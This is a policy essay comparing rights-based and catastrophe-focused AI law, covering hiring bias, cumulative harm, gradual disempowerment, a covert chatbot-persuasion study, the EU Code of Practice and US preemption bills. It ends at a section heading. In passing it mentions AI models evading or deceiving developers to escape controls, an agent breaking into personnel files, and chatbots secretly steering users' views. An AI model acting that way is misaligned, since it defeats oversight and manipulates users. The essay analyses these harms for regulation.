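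People whom a model disadvantages slightly and unintentionally have the least protection. Each sees only their own rejection. Employers and developers could find the pattern by comparing results across groups, but Colorado no longer plans to require this, and the EEOC has largely stopped pursuing such cases. That leaves class actions, which are slow and need data that companies hold. The Workday case began in 2023, and more than three years later the court was still deciding which claims could go forward.

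Rewriting SB 53 would not help these applicants much. They would gain more from a law that made employers test hiring software and publish the results by race and sex. New York City has required bias audits of such tools since July 2023, but a city can do little for applicants elsewhere.

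## Which AI harms do both kinds of law miss?

Even strict bias audits of every employer would leave some harms unnoticed. Suppose ten supermarket chains each use software that wrongly rejects 10% of suitable applicants for a reason unrelated to sex or race, such as an unusual CV layout. If the ten programs make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject the same suitable applicant is:

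0.1^10 = 1 in 10 billion

If all ten chains license the same hiring model and it makes the same mistakes each time, an applicant has a 1 in 10 chance of being wrongly rejected by every chain, although each chain's error rate is still 10%. Discrimination law does not protect people with odd CVs. In Europe an applicant could ask each chain for an explanation, but no single chain shut her out of the whole trade. California's SB 53 doesn't apply either, because nobody has died and there is no incident to report.

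Both kinds of law miss cumulative harm, which builds up from many small effects, each of which may be lawful. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that such harms attract less attention than catastrophes because there is no single event for people to picture. *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), calls them a blind spot in EU law. Heidi Lund, who wrote it, explains in an interview published by the board that EU rules focus on individual harm, an identifiable incident and a clear cause.

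The AI Act's rules on systemic risk are a partial exception, since they cover harm to society as a whole. But each developer assesses only its own models, so no company has to assess the combined effect of all developers' models.

### Individual, collective and societal harm

Rights-based laws have particular trouble with cumulative harm because they usually rely on a victim. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, distinguishes three kinds of harm, using biased facial recognition as an example. A person whom the system misidentifies because of her skin color suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across the affected group. Societal harm affects the interest everyone shares in living in a society that treats its members equally. Even people the system always identifies correctly have this interest, just as people who never go to court have an interest in honest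 courts.

Societal harm often comes with some individual harm, so in principle a victim could sue. Smuha gives three reasons why this may not happen: the victim may not know about the harm, may find it too small to justify the cost of a case, or may have consented to the practice in return for something she wanted. For instance, someone who accepts a free app's privacy terms may help a company target voters who have never used the app.

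The distinction between societal and collective harm matters in law because it affects who can bring a case. If only misidentified people have an interest at stake, only they can sue. The distinction would matter for this reason even if a skeptic were right that society's interest in equality is just the sum of its members' interests, and that societal harm is therefore the same as collective harm.

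Smuha concedes that societal harms are too varied for a single remedy and that many of them are not specific to AI. Some of her criticism is out of date because she was assessing the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. The final Act gives people a right to complain to an authority, which the draft lacked.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Small harms might also add up to a catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization. A decisive risk is a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system seizing resources to pursue a harmful goal. An accumulative risk is a series of smaller disruptions that weaken institutions until a shock they could once have survived destroys them. She compares this to climate change, in which each greenhouse gas emission does little damage on its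 own.

Her main example is set in 2040, after years of deepfakes, hacked household devices, mass surveillance and job losses. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread and governments that no longer trust one another go to war. SB 53 could cover the risk of that attack if a frontier model carried it out without human oversight. Privacy law could cover some of the earlier surveillance, but neither law would require anyone to check how fragile the whole system had become.

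Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the Covid-19 pandemic showed. But the pandemic is mixed evidence for her, because most economies recovered from it. The second objection is that nobody could predict how so many small disruptions would interact. She replies that a realistic model has to be complex, and proposes a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share their data. Her reply is a good reason to monitor, but she doesn't say what level of disruption should cause alarm.

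Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in such scenarios the harms reinforce one another while hardly anyone resists effectively. In reality, people organize, change their minds and demand new rules. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, but in her 2040 example no one resists successfully. If Jedlička is right, slow harms are less likely to build up unchecked into a collapse, but the resistance could itself lead to serious conflict.

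### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people might also lose control without a collapse or any AI system rebelling. They start from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Workers receive about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so companies have to attract both workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders.

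If AI did most of the work that institutions now need people to do, institutions would have less reason to serve people. Governments that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because they depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A company that let AI make decisions could outcompete one that kept people checking AI's decisions, so each company would have a reason to delegate. Fixing one problem might also worsen another. If a government taxed AI companies to support people without jobs, those people would rely for their income on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

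*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes loss of control as a build-up of many local, often rational decisions to delegate. SB 53's definition covers only models that evade their developer or user, so it misses cases where users hand over control willingly. Rights-based law also fits this process poorly, since replacing a worker with software usually infringes nobody's rights. The AI Act requires human oversight only for uses on its high-risk list.

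The essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which its author describes as rough notes, disputes the economic part of the argument. It argues that even if nobody earned wages, people would still own companies and could tax the AI systems' earnings. A few owners and officials might become extremely powerful, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control unless the AI systems were also misaligned, meaning they pursued goals their owners did not share. It adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be an improvement, given how flawed human decision-makers are.

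This is a serious objection to the claim that everyone would lose influence. It makes less difference to the legal gap, because neither SB 53 nor the AI Act would stop a small group from gaining power through lawful competition.

The essay also argues that governments could deal with a gradual problem as it emerged, with better information than they have now. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the process would weaken the means of correcting it, such as voting and strikes. The disagreement depends partly on whether anyone could detect the problem in its early stages.

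### Covert persuasion as a test

A company could secretly instruct its chatbot to steer users toward a policy it favors. No user would suffer an obvious loss, and few would notice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well this works. They built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

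The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each person's view.

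| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

Part of the explanation is that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. By the end, 60% had. But even among people who received a covert argument, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest, yet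 their opinions moved no further. In weekly surveys, the effect did not clearly grow over time.

These results count against the simplest account of slow harm, in which small nudges steadily add up. They are less informative about longer or broader influence. The experiment covered one policy and one deliberately restrained instruction, and participants knew they were in a study. It didn't test years of use, a model trained to persuade, or several popular chatbots with the same slant. The results also have little bearing on harms that don't depend on changing opinions, such as the shared hiring errors or the replacement of workers.

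The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it. This is some evidence for the kind of resistance Jedlička expects, although the group used the chatbot about as much as the others did during the experiment.

Even a tiny effect could matter in a close vote. A shift of one percentage point among 10 million voters is 100,000 votes, though this experiment could not distinguish one point from zero. SB 53 would not cover such a campaign. The AI Act bans some manipulative techniques, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It also lists systems intended to influence elections or referendums as high-risk, but that category would not cover a campaign about basic income when no vote was planned. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to covering one, because it calls for developers of the most capable models to assess the risk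 of harmful manipulation.

### Military, security and federal uses

Legislators left out some other harms on purpose. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems that governments or contractors use exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A European intelligence agency's use of AI to search millions of private messages could therefore fall outside the Act. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. If the US military used a frontier model to select targets and a lawful strike killed 60 civilians, the deaths would not count, even though they would exceed SB 53's threshold.

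The AI Act excludes military and national security uses because the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, but it applies if ordinary police start using a military system. SB 53 excludes federal activity because a US state has little power to regulate the federal government, but the exclusion covers only lawful activity.

Other laws still restrict these uses. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's mass interception of communications violated the right to privacy. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians, and many countries have agreed to review new weapons before using them. But secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check compliance. The exclusions also cover the institutions in which Kulveit and colleagues consider human participation an important safeguard, because an automated force would have fewer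 people who could refuse an order.

### Could a law limit cumulative harm?

A common objection is that cumulative harm is too vague to legislate for. Companies need to know in advance what they may do, and they could not work that out from a ban on "weakening society". A government could also use such a ban against its critics.

Air quality law shows that legislators can limit a total without blaming any single source. The EU limits what each car may emit, and separately limits how much nitrogen dioxide the air may contain. Since 2010 the annual average limit has been 40 micrograms per cubic meter, and it falls to 20 in 2030. Imagine a street where the background level is 15 and every thousand cars a day add 1.5. With 20,000 cars a day, the level is:

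15 + 20 × 1.5 = 45

The air on a street can exceed the legal pollution limit even if every car meets its own emissions limit. The authorities must then draw up a plan to reduce the pollution, for example by restricting traffic. In *Janecek* (2008), which concerned particles in Munich's air, the EU's Court of Justice held that people directly affected can demand such a plan. They don't have to identify which cars polluted their street.

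The limit on nitrogen dioxide did not prevent diesel pollution in Europe. Many cities exceeded it for years, and the Court of Justice ruled against France in 2019 and Germany in 2021 for persistent breaches. The law covered this harm, but enforcement failed, and public measurements helped to prove the breaches.

Measurement is also where the comparison with AI is weakest. Nitrogen dioxide has a standard unit, and epidemiologists can estimate how it affects death rates, but nobody has a comparable unit for human influence or the health of a democracy. Smuha acknowledges this difficulty but suggests breaking such interests into parts, as existing indexes of the rule of law do.

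Some parts of these harms can already be measured. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and look for a political shift in its answers.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe problem, a potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. On a service that handled 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 10,000 affected conversations daily. In a separate set of conversations that users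 had rated, moderate or severe problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers could not determine.

Users gave these conversations higher ratings than average, so a regulator that waited for complaints might miss the problem. But Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could rarely see what users did afterwards. Outsiders would also need Anthropic's data to repeat the study.

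None of these measures yet justifies a numerical limit like the one for nitrogen dioxide. They could support a duty to monitor and publish, which Smuha would introduce first. She also proposes a public body modeled on the European Environment Agency and a right to challenge public authorities' unlawful use of AI without proving personal harm. Kommerskollegium wants regulators to make fuller use of the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and proposes no new legislation.

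Hiring may be the easiest place to start, because rejections are simple to count. A regulator could compare employers that use the same model and count the applicants the model rejects everywhere they apply. California already requires employers to keep the records, but somebody would have to combine them across employers.

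## Does protection against one kind of harm come at the expense of the other?

A government could in principle count job rejections across employers and also check whether new models can escape their developers' control, but many people who work on one problem believe the other gets in the way. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A few months later the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender replied in *Scientific American* that people should focus on the real harm AI was already causing instead of "end-of-humanity hype".

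The complaint that one kind of protection comes at the expense of the other can mean three things. Stories about catastrophe may draw public attention away from discrimination. A legal text may address catastrophic risks in place of rights. Politicians may give up one kind of protection to win votes for the other. Each claim needs its own evidence, because the public could care about both problems while legislators traded one protection for the other.

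### Public attention

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about attention in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias, others read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In May and June they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

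| Effect of the existential-risk headlines on ratings of | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only three of these effects were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests: both increases in the first row and the February increase in the second. The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. If anything, they also made people think AI more capable of causing present harms, whereas distraction would have made them think it less capable.

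The fall of 0.42 in May is the best evidence for distraction, and it only just missed significance (adjusted P = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses. If none of the effects were real, about three of the tests would still look significant at the usual 5% level before correction. When they repeated the measurement in June, they found a small rise. Their reported P value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.4, so the June result is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as May's but is compatible with a small one.

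The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats this study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The study supports a narrower conclusion, because participants read five headlines once and the study did not follow them through months of news coverage. Its main measures were also separate ratings, so participants could give both kinds of harm a nine out of ten without having to choose between them, as a parliamentary committee with limited time must.

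We can therefore learn little about institutions from the experiments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. This effect is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it as carefully as Hoes and Gilardi measured individual opinions.

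In one recent case, it was a present harm that took up legislators' time that a bill on catastrophic AI risks might have used. Senator Ted Cruz chairs the US Senate committee handling the bill. Stan reported that in summer 2026 Cruz cancelled a session for amending and voting on legislation because he wanted to focus on child safety.

### How discrimination left the Code of Practice's main list

The EU's Code of Practice is a better test of whether addressing catastrophic risks leads drafters to leave rights out of legal texts. The AI Act defines systemic risk to include harm to fundamental rights but doesn't specify which risks a developer must test for. The European Commission asked independent experts to fill in such details, with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups.

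The first draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, in November 2024, listed six types of systemic risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, manipulation, the automation of AI research and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination had moved to an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration", which a company could review and then decide to do nothing more.

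The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, objected within days. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that Recital 110 of the Act names harmful bias, discrimination and threats to privacy. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups complained that the draft included fundamental rights only "on an informational basis". They added that the draft departed from the international scientific report on AI safety, which treats risks to rights as risks from general-purpose models. The letter also cited a press report that EU legislators had expressed "great concern" about the Code.

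The drafters' reason came from the Act's definition of systemic risk, which must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Discrimination fits this definition badly, since the Dutch tax authority discriminated against thousands of parents with a small risk-scoring model. Bias also does not clearly grow as models improve. In the hiring experiment by Gao and colleagues, it changed direction.

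In April, civil society groups answered this argument in 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025). They argued that risks to rights are linked to how developers train and fine-tune general-purpose models, as other safety frameworks recognize. They also warned that leaving these risks off the main list could mislead developers about their duties under the Act.

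The drafters read the word "specific" correctly, but a very strict reading would give the Act's reference to fundamental rights little effect. It would also weaken the case for keeping risks such as propaganda on the list, because weaker models can write propaganda too. Under a more moderate reading, a risk would qualify if an advanced model made the harm much larger. A bias that thousands of hiring tools inherit from one popular model could meet that test, since employers choose the model partly for its capabilities.

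### What the final Code requires for fundamental rights

The experts finished the Code in July 2025. The final text, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

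Discrimination did not return to the main list, but the wording on rights was firmer than in March. When signatories compile the risks their model could pose, they "will draw upon" a list of examples that includes non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. They then decide which of the compiled risks are systemic.

Suppose a developer expects thousands of hiring tools to use its new model. It must put discrimination on its initial list of risks if the model could cause discrimination on a systemic scale. The developer then asks whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, whether it would have a significant impact on the EU market, and whether that impact could spread through the companies that use the model. If any answer is no, the developer can stop assessing that risk.

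| | The four named risks | Large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer have to consider it? | Yes | Yes, if the model could pose the risk |
| Who decides whether it is systemic? | The Code | The developer, using the three conditions |
| Scenarios, tests and estimates of probability and severity | Always | Only if the developer finds it systemic |
| Standard for acceptable risk | Measurable tiers, based on what the model can do | The same, or other criteria if tiers don't suit the risk |
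| Report to the AI Office | Results of the assessment | How the developer searched for such risks, plus results for any it found systemic |

The reporting duty may matter more than it seems, because a developer that dismisses discrimination as a risk still has to describe how it looked for such risks, and the AI Office can question that description. The public may learn less, because companies only have to publish summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

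After harm occurs, the Code's 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents also covers breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Reporting helps least with diffuse rights violations, because someone has to notice a breach before reporting it.

The Code also can't change the Act. Under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a developer that followed it but ignored an obvious systemic risk to rights could still break the law. But companies and officials will probably spend most of their effort on the four named risks.

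The claim about legal texts is partly right, because protection for rights weakened during the drafting. But there is little evidence that discrimination was taken off the list of risks to make room for a catastrophic one. Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control were on the list from the start, and the automation of AI research also stopped being a separate item. The drafters could have restored discrimination without removing anything else. Doing so would have added to companies' testing costs, but the more important dispute was over what the Act's definition allowed.

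### The Digital Omnibus

The EU's Digital Omnibus looks like a political bargain. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 to simplify digital rules. The final law postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, until December 2027, while the AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on schedule in August 2026. For the 16 months in between, the EU can fine a developer for neglecting catastrophic risks but can't enforce the high-risk duties against a provider of biased hiring software.

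The delay would be a bargain between the two causes only if somebody had accepted it in exchange for stronger rules on catastrophe. The Omnibus doesn't show this. The August date was already in the 2024 Act, so nobody had to give up hiring rules to get it. The official reasons for the delay were practical, and companies had lobbied for more time.

The rules on general-purpose models were easier to start. They apply to a handful of developers, one office in Brussels enforces them, and the Code was ready. The high-risk rules apply to thousands of companies and depend on authorities in 27 countries. A government that wants quick results may therefore favor catastrophe rules even if it cares just as much about discrimination.

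The Omnibus also strengthened some rights. Early in 2026, a scandal over sexualized images that users had made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, increased support for action against "nudifier" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people. The law added two bans, including one on such apps, and both took effect a year before the postponed duties.

Legislators who were trading rights for protection against catastrophe would have had little reason to add these bans. The law instead treats two kinds of rights violation differently. Victims of a fake nude image can see what somebody has done to them, and a ban needs few technical standards. Applicants usually don't know when software has marked them down, and the rules meant to protect them need a lot of preparation.

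### What Congress might trade

In the United States, the bargain concerns preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Companies want one national rule, and some legislators would grant it in return for federal duties on developers of the most capable models. This could weaken the protection of rights if Congress replaced state laws on hiring or privacy with rules that cover only catastrophes.

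In July 2025 Congress considered preempting state AI laws with almost nothing in return. A budget bill would have put a ten-year pause on state laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The Senate removed the pause by 99 votes to 1, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The pause would have applied to both rights-based and catastrophe-based laws, so supporters of either kind had reason to oppose it.

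The plans of 2026 offer more in exchange:

| Plan | Duties on catastrophic risk | State laws it would override |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, House draft, June | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, outside audits every six months | Laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, House bill, July | Similar, with tiers by size of developer | State rules on transparency, audits and reporting for catastrophic risk |
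| Senate negotiations, September | A duty to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophe, and a federal power to block unsafe models | State AI laws, with no published text to show which |

The June draft came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would most affect catastrophe-based state laws, especially California's SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. It would leave in force general laws and laws on how companies offer or use AI after release. Employment discrimination law would survive, and New York City's bias audits and most of Colorado's new act very likely would too.

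The draft would therefore mainly replace state catastrophe rules with federal ones. The federal rules would be better in some ways. The draft has no "single incident" condition, so it could cover the earlier example of twelve unconnected attackers, which SB 53 misses. Developers might also have to report a loss of control that hurt nobody, because the draft's definition of a critical safety incident doesn't require actual harm.

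In other ways the draft is weaker. Unlike SB 53, it leaves out incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. It also applies only to developers with revenue above $50 million. A start-up with $40 million in revenue and billions from investors could train a frontier model without any of the federal duties, and no state could regulate how it developed the model. The draft would create a gap in protection against catastrophe that SB 53 doesn't have.

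Some rights-based protections would be at risk too. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many state laws mix rules on development with rules on use, for instance by requiring a risk assessment before an employer gets a hiring tool. A law that made a developer retrain its model to remove a bias might not survive. Trahan's office says the draft would override a California law that makes companies disclose summaries of their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. People who want to know whether a company trained a model on their work or personal information would then lose a source of evidence.

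Groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed the June draft. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI, a legal research group, called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework but advised against passing it, preferring a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

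The sponsors narrowed their plan in July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the new bill as a single national standard for reporting and auditing catastrophic risk. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the sponsors' summary names the three state laws the bill would displace, from California, New York and Illinois. The plan is therefore even more clearly an exchange of state catastrophe-based rules for a federal one.

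The July bill also dropped the June draft's protection for whistleblowers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes this omission. If the bill displaced SB 53's whistleblower protection, employees could lose their right to sue over retaliation, with no replacement.

The Senate plan could weaken rights protections more. Cruz has been negotiating it with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Stan reports that companies could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block a model, and that the senators had not settled how much power the government would have. If the final text overrode every state law on AI, Colorado's act and California's rules on automated hiring might disappear while the federal duties would cover only catastrophe, which is the exchange critics fear.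 If it overrode only laws on model development, it would weaken rights protections much less.

None of this had become law by early December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, Targeted News Service reported. The updated plan still focuses on audits and reporting for frontier models, but its effect on state laws will depend on the wording of the full text.

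Of the three claims, the one about bargains deserves the most concern, though neither house of Congress has yet passed a law that trades rights for protection against catastrophe. The risk is that preemption gives legislators an easy way to make that trade, and the people who would lose state protection against biased software mostly have no part in the negotiations.

### Audits, incident reports and other common ground

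Some researchers think the conflict is mostly a misunderstanding. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that the two communities share many problems and should work together. Gilardi draws a similar lesson from the survey experiments, and told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

Outside audits are the most obvious overlap between the two approaches. Under the June House draft, large developers would have to give licensed auditors unredacted documents. An auditor checking a model for racial bias needs much the same access, and the same rules on trade secrets and auditor independence. Once Congress had created such a system, adding a check for discrimination would cost less than building a second one.

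Auditors under the draft would assess only whether a developer was managing catastrophic risk. A model could pass that audit and still mark down every job applicant with a career break. Auditing the model alone would also miss bias that an employer introduces through its own settings. Agreement on audits will help protect rights only if legislators explicitly require auditors to look for discrimination, and if employers' tools are audited too.

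Incident reporting already serves both aims in Europe. Signatories of the Code use one system to report stolen model weights, deaths and violations of fundamental rights. In each report, they must identify the victim or affected group, explain what happened and state what they intend to do. If a report showed that an AI agent had broken into a company's personnel files, a regulator could investigate the loss of control and the breach of privacy together. The American plans include a comparable channel, but only for catastrophic risks and safety incidents.

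Protecting whistleblowers would also help prevent both kinds of harm. Employees are often the first to learn that a model has misbehaved in testing, and officials knew of legal doubts about Robodebt years before the courts stopped it.

The two camps' interests conflict over monitoring. Someone who wants help making a nerve agent could spread the questions over dozens of harmless-looking conversations. To detect this, a developer may need to store and analyze chats from millions of people who have done nothing wrong. Storing chats longer and reading them more closely would catch more attackers but also intrude further on everyone's privacy.

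Samwald and colleagues suggest "privacy-preserving logging" as one way for developers to monitor their models. A developer could have software flag suspicious patterns and let employees read only the flagged conversations. This would reduce the intrusion but not remove it, because the software would still process every chat. European judges would probably apply the proportionality test and ask whether a less intrusive method would detect attackers equally well.

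## Have combined regimes worked for industrial accidents, medical research, finance and climate?

Governments combined individual rights with protection against disasters long before they regulated AI. Some put both in one law, and others linked separate laws or agencies. Their results give a rough idea of whether combined regimes work.

A combined regime passes the coverage test if it covers harms that a rights-based or catastrophe-based law alone missed. It passes the conduct test if companies, researchers or governments behave differently because of it. It passes the balance test if neither half takes money, staff or legal force from the other. Conduct is the hardest to judge, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the rules.

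### Chemical plants and their neighbors

On 10 July 1976 a chemical reactor overheated near Seveso, a town north of Milan, and released a cloud containing highly toxic dioxin. The authorities did not begin evacuating people until about two weeks later. Nobody died of immediate poisoning, but nearly 200 people, most of them children, developed a severe skin disease. In 1982 European governments adopted a directive to prevent such accidents. The current version, Seveso III, covers about 11,000 sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances.

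The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) requires operators to identify what could go wrong and take steps to prevent it. "Upper-tier" sites, which hold the largest quantities of dangerous substances, must also file safety reports, and most need an emergency plan for the surrounding area. The directive also gives rights to people who live nearby. The authorities must tell them what to do in an accident, even if nobody asks, and must consult them before approving a new plant or a major change to one. Residents can seek a legal review if an authority refuses them information, and can challenge its decisions on such projects.

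A case from Italy shows why residents need these rights even where safety rules exist. In 1976 an explosion at a fertilizer factory near Manfredonia put 150 people in hospital with arsenic poisoning. Italy later classified the factory as high-risk under the rules that implemented the first Seveso directive, but officials did not tell people living a kilometer away about the dangers. In *Guerra v. Italy* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that this failure to inform them violated their right to private and family life. The judgment supports the combined approach on coverage because it identified a harm that official safety checks had missed, but it came four years after the factory had stopped making fertilizer.

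The favourable accident figures are less reliable than they look. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) gives an average of 22 major accidents a year for 2019–2022, compared with just under 30 for 2005–2022. The figure of 22 matches the yearly average for all 87 events in the EU's accident database for those four years, but 24 of them were near misses and one was an "other" event. The remaining 62 were major accidents, which comes to 15.5 a year, or about one for every 700 sites.

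Even 15.5 may be too low, because countries can take two years to publish a report and the database leaves out accidents still under investigation. The database lists 24 major accidents for 2021 and only six for 2022. The Commission's text gives 40 deaths over the four years, but the deaths in its chart add up to 24. The chart shows none in 2021, although an explosion at a waste plant in Leverkusen, Germany, killed seven people that July.

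The Commission treats these figures as evidence that the directive keeps accidents rare. The figures are consistent with that, but they include no comparison with similar sites outside the directive. Four years is also too short to judge rare disasters. In 2001 an explosion at a Toulouse fertilizer factory covered by the Seveso rules killed 31 people. A similar accident in 2019–2022 would have nearly doubled the death toll for those years.

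There is more direct evidence that the rules changed conduct. Authorities in nine countries shut down 67 sites during those four years because their safety measures were seriously deficient. Inspections of lower-tier sites also became more frequent:

| | 2015–2018 | 2019–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-tier sites that authorities inspected every year | 69% | 65% |
| Lower-tier sites that authorities inspected at least every three years | 65% | 86% |
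| Upper-tier sites whose neighbors received safety information | 91% | 96% |

Emergency planning got worse. The directive requires authorities to test emergency plans at least every three years, but in 2022 they had not done so for 21% of the plans. Most blamed the pandemic.

The Commission counts accidents, inspections and leaflets, but it has no figures on how often authorities consulted residents or how often residents went to court. Its data therefore can't show whether the directive's provisions on consultation and access to the courts work.

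The two aims can also conflict, because a detailed list of the chemicals at an industrial site helps saboteurs as well as neighbors. In 2017 France restricted the publication of sensitive details about such sites for fear of terrorism. Two years later a fire at the Lubrizol chemical plant sent a plume of smoke over Rouen, and the authorities took five days to publish a list of what had burned.

### Research participants and dangerous pathogens

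From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service studied about 400 Black men in Alabama who had syphilis. It did not tell them their diagnosis, and it withheld penicillin even after it became the standard treatment. The scandal led Congress to pass the National Research Act in 1974. The resulting regulation, known as the Common Rule, usually requires federally funded researchers to obtain informed consent from the people they study. An ethics committee called an institutional review board must approve the study before it begins.

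Review boards are not responsible for preventing catastrophes. They weigh the risks to participants against the expected benefits, but under the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2018), they should not count the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. In 2011 scientists in Rotterdam and Wisconsin altered bird flu viruses until they spread through the air between ferrets. An accident with such a virus might have started a pandemic, but the experiments fell outside the boards' responsibility because they had no human participants.

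Separate biosafety rules deal with that kind of danger. Since 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has set rules for genetic engineering, which local biosafety committees apply. A gene therapy trial needs approval under both systems, but this doesn't guarantee safety. In 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial in Philadelphia that an ethics board and an NIH committee had both approved. The consent form he signed did not mention that monkeys had died in earlier tests.

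Some dangerous work falls outside both systems. Suppose a company with no federal funding alters a common cold virus so that it spreads more easily between animals. No review board would examine the experiment, because it has no human participants, and NIH's rules would not apply without NIH funding. A federal program regulates anyone who holds certain pathogens, such as Ebola virus, but common cold viruses are not on its list. People living near the laboratory would have no say in the experiment.

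### The state of the pathogen rules in late 2026

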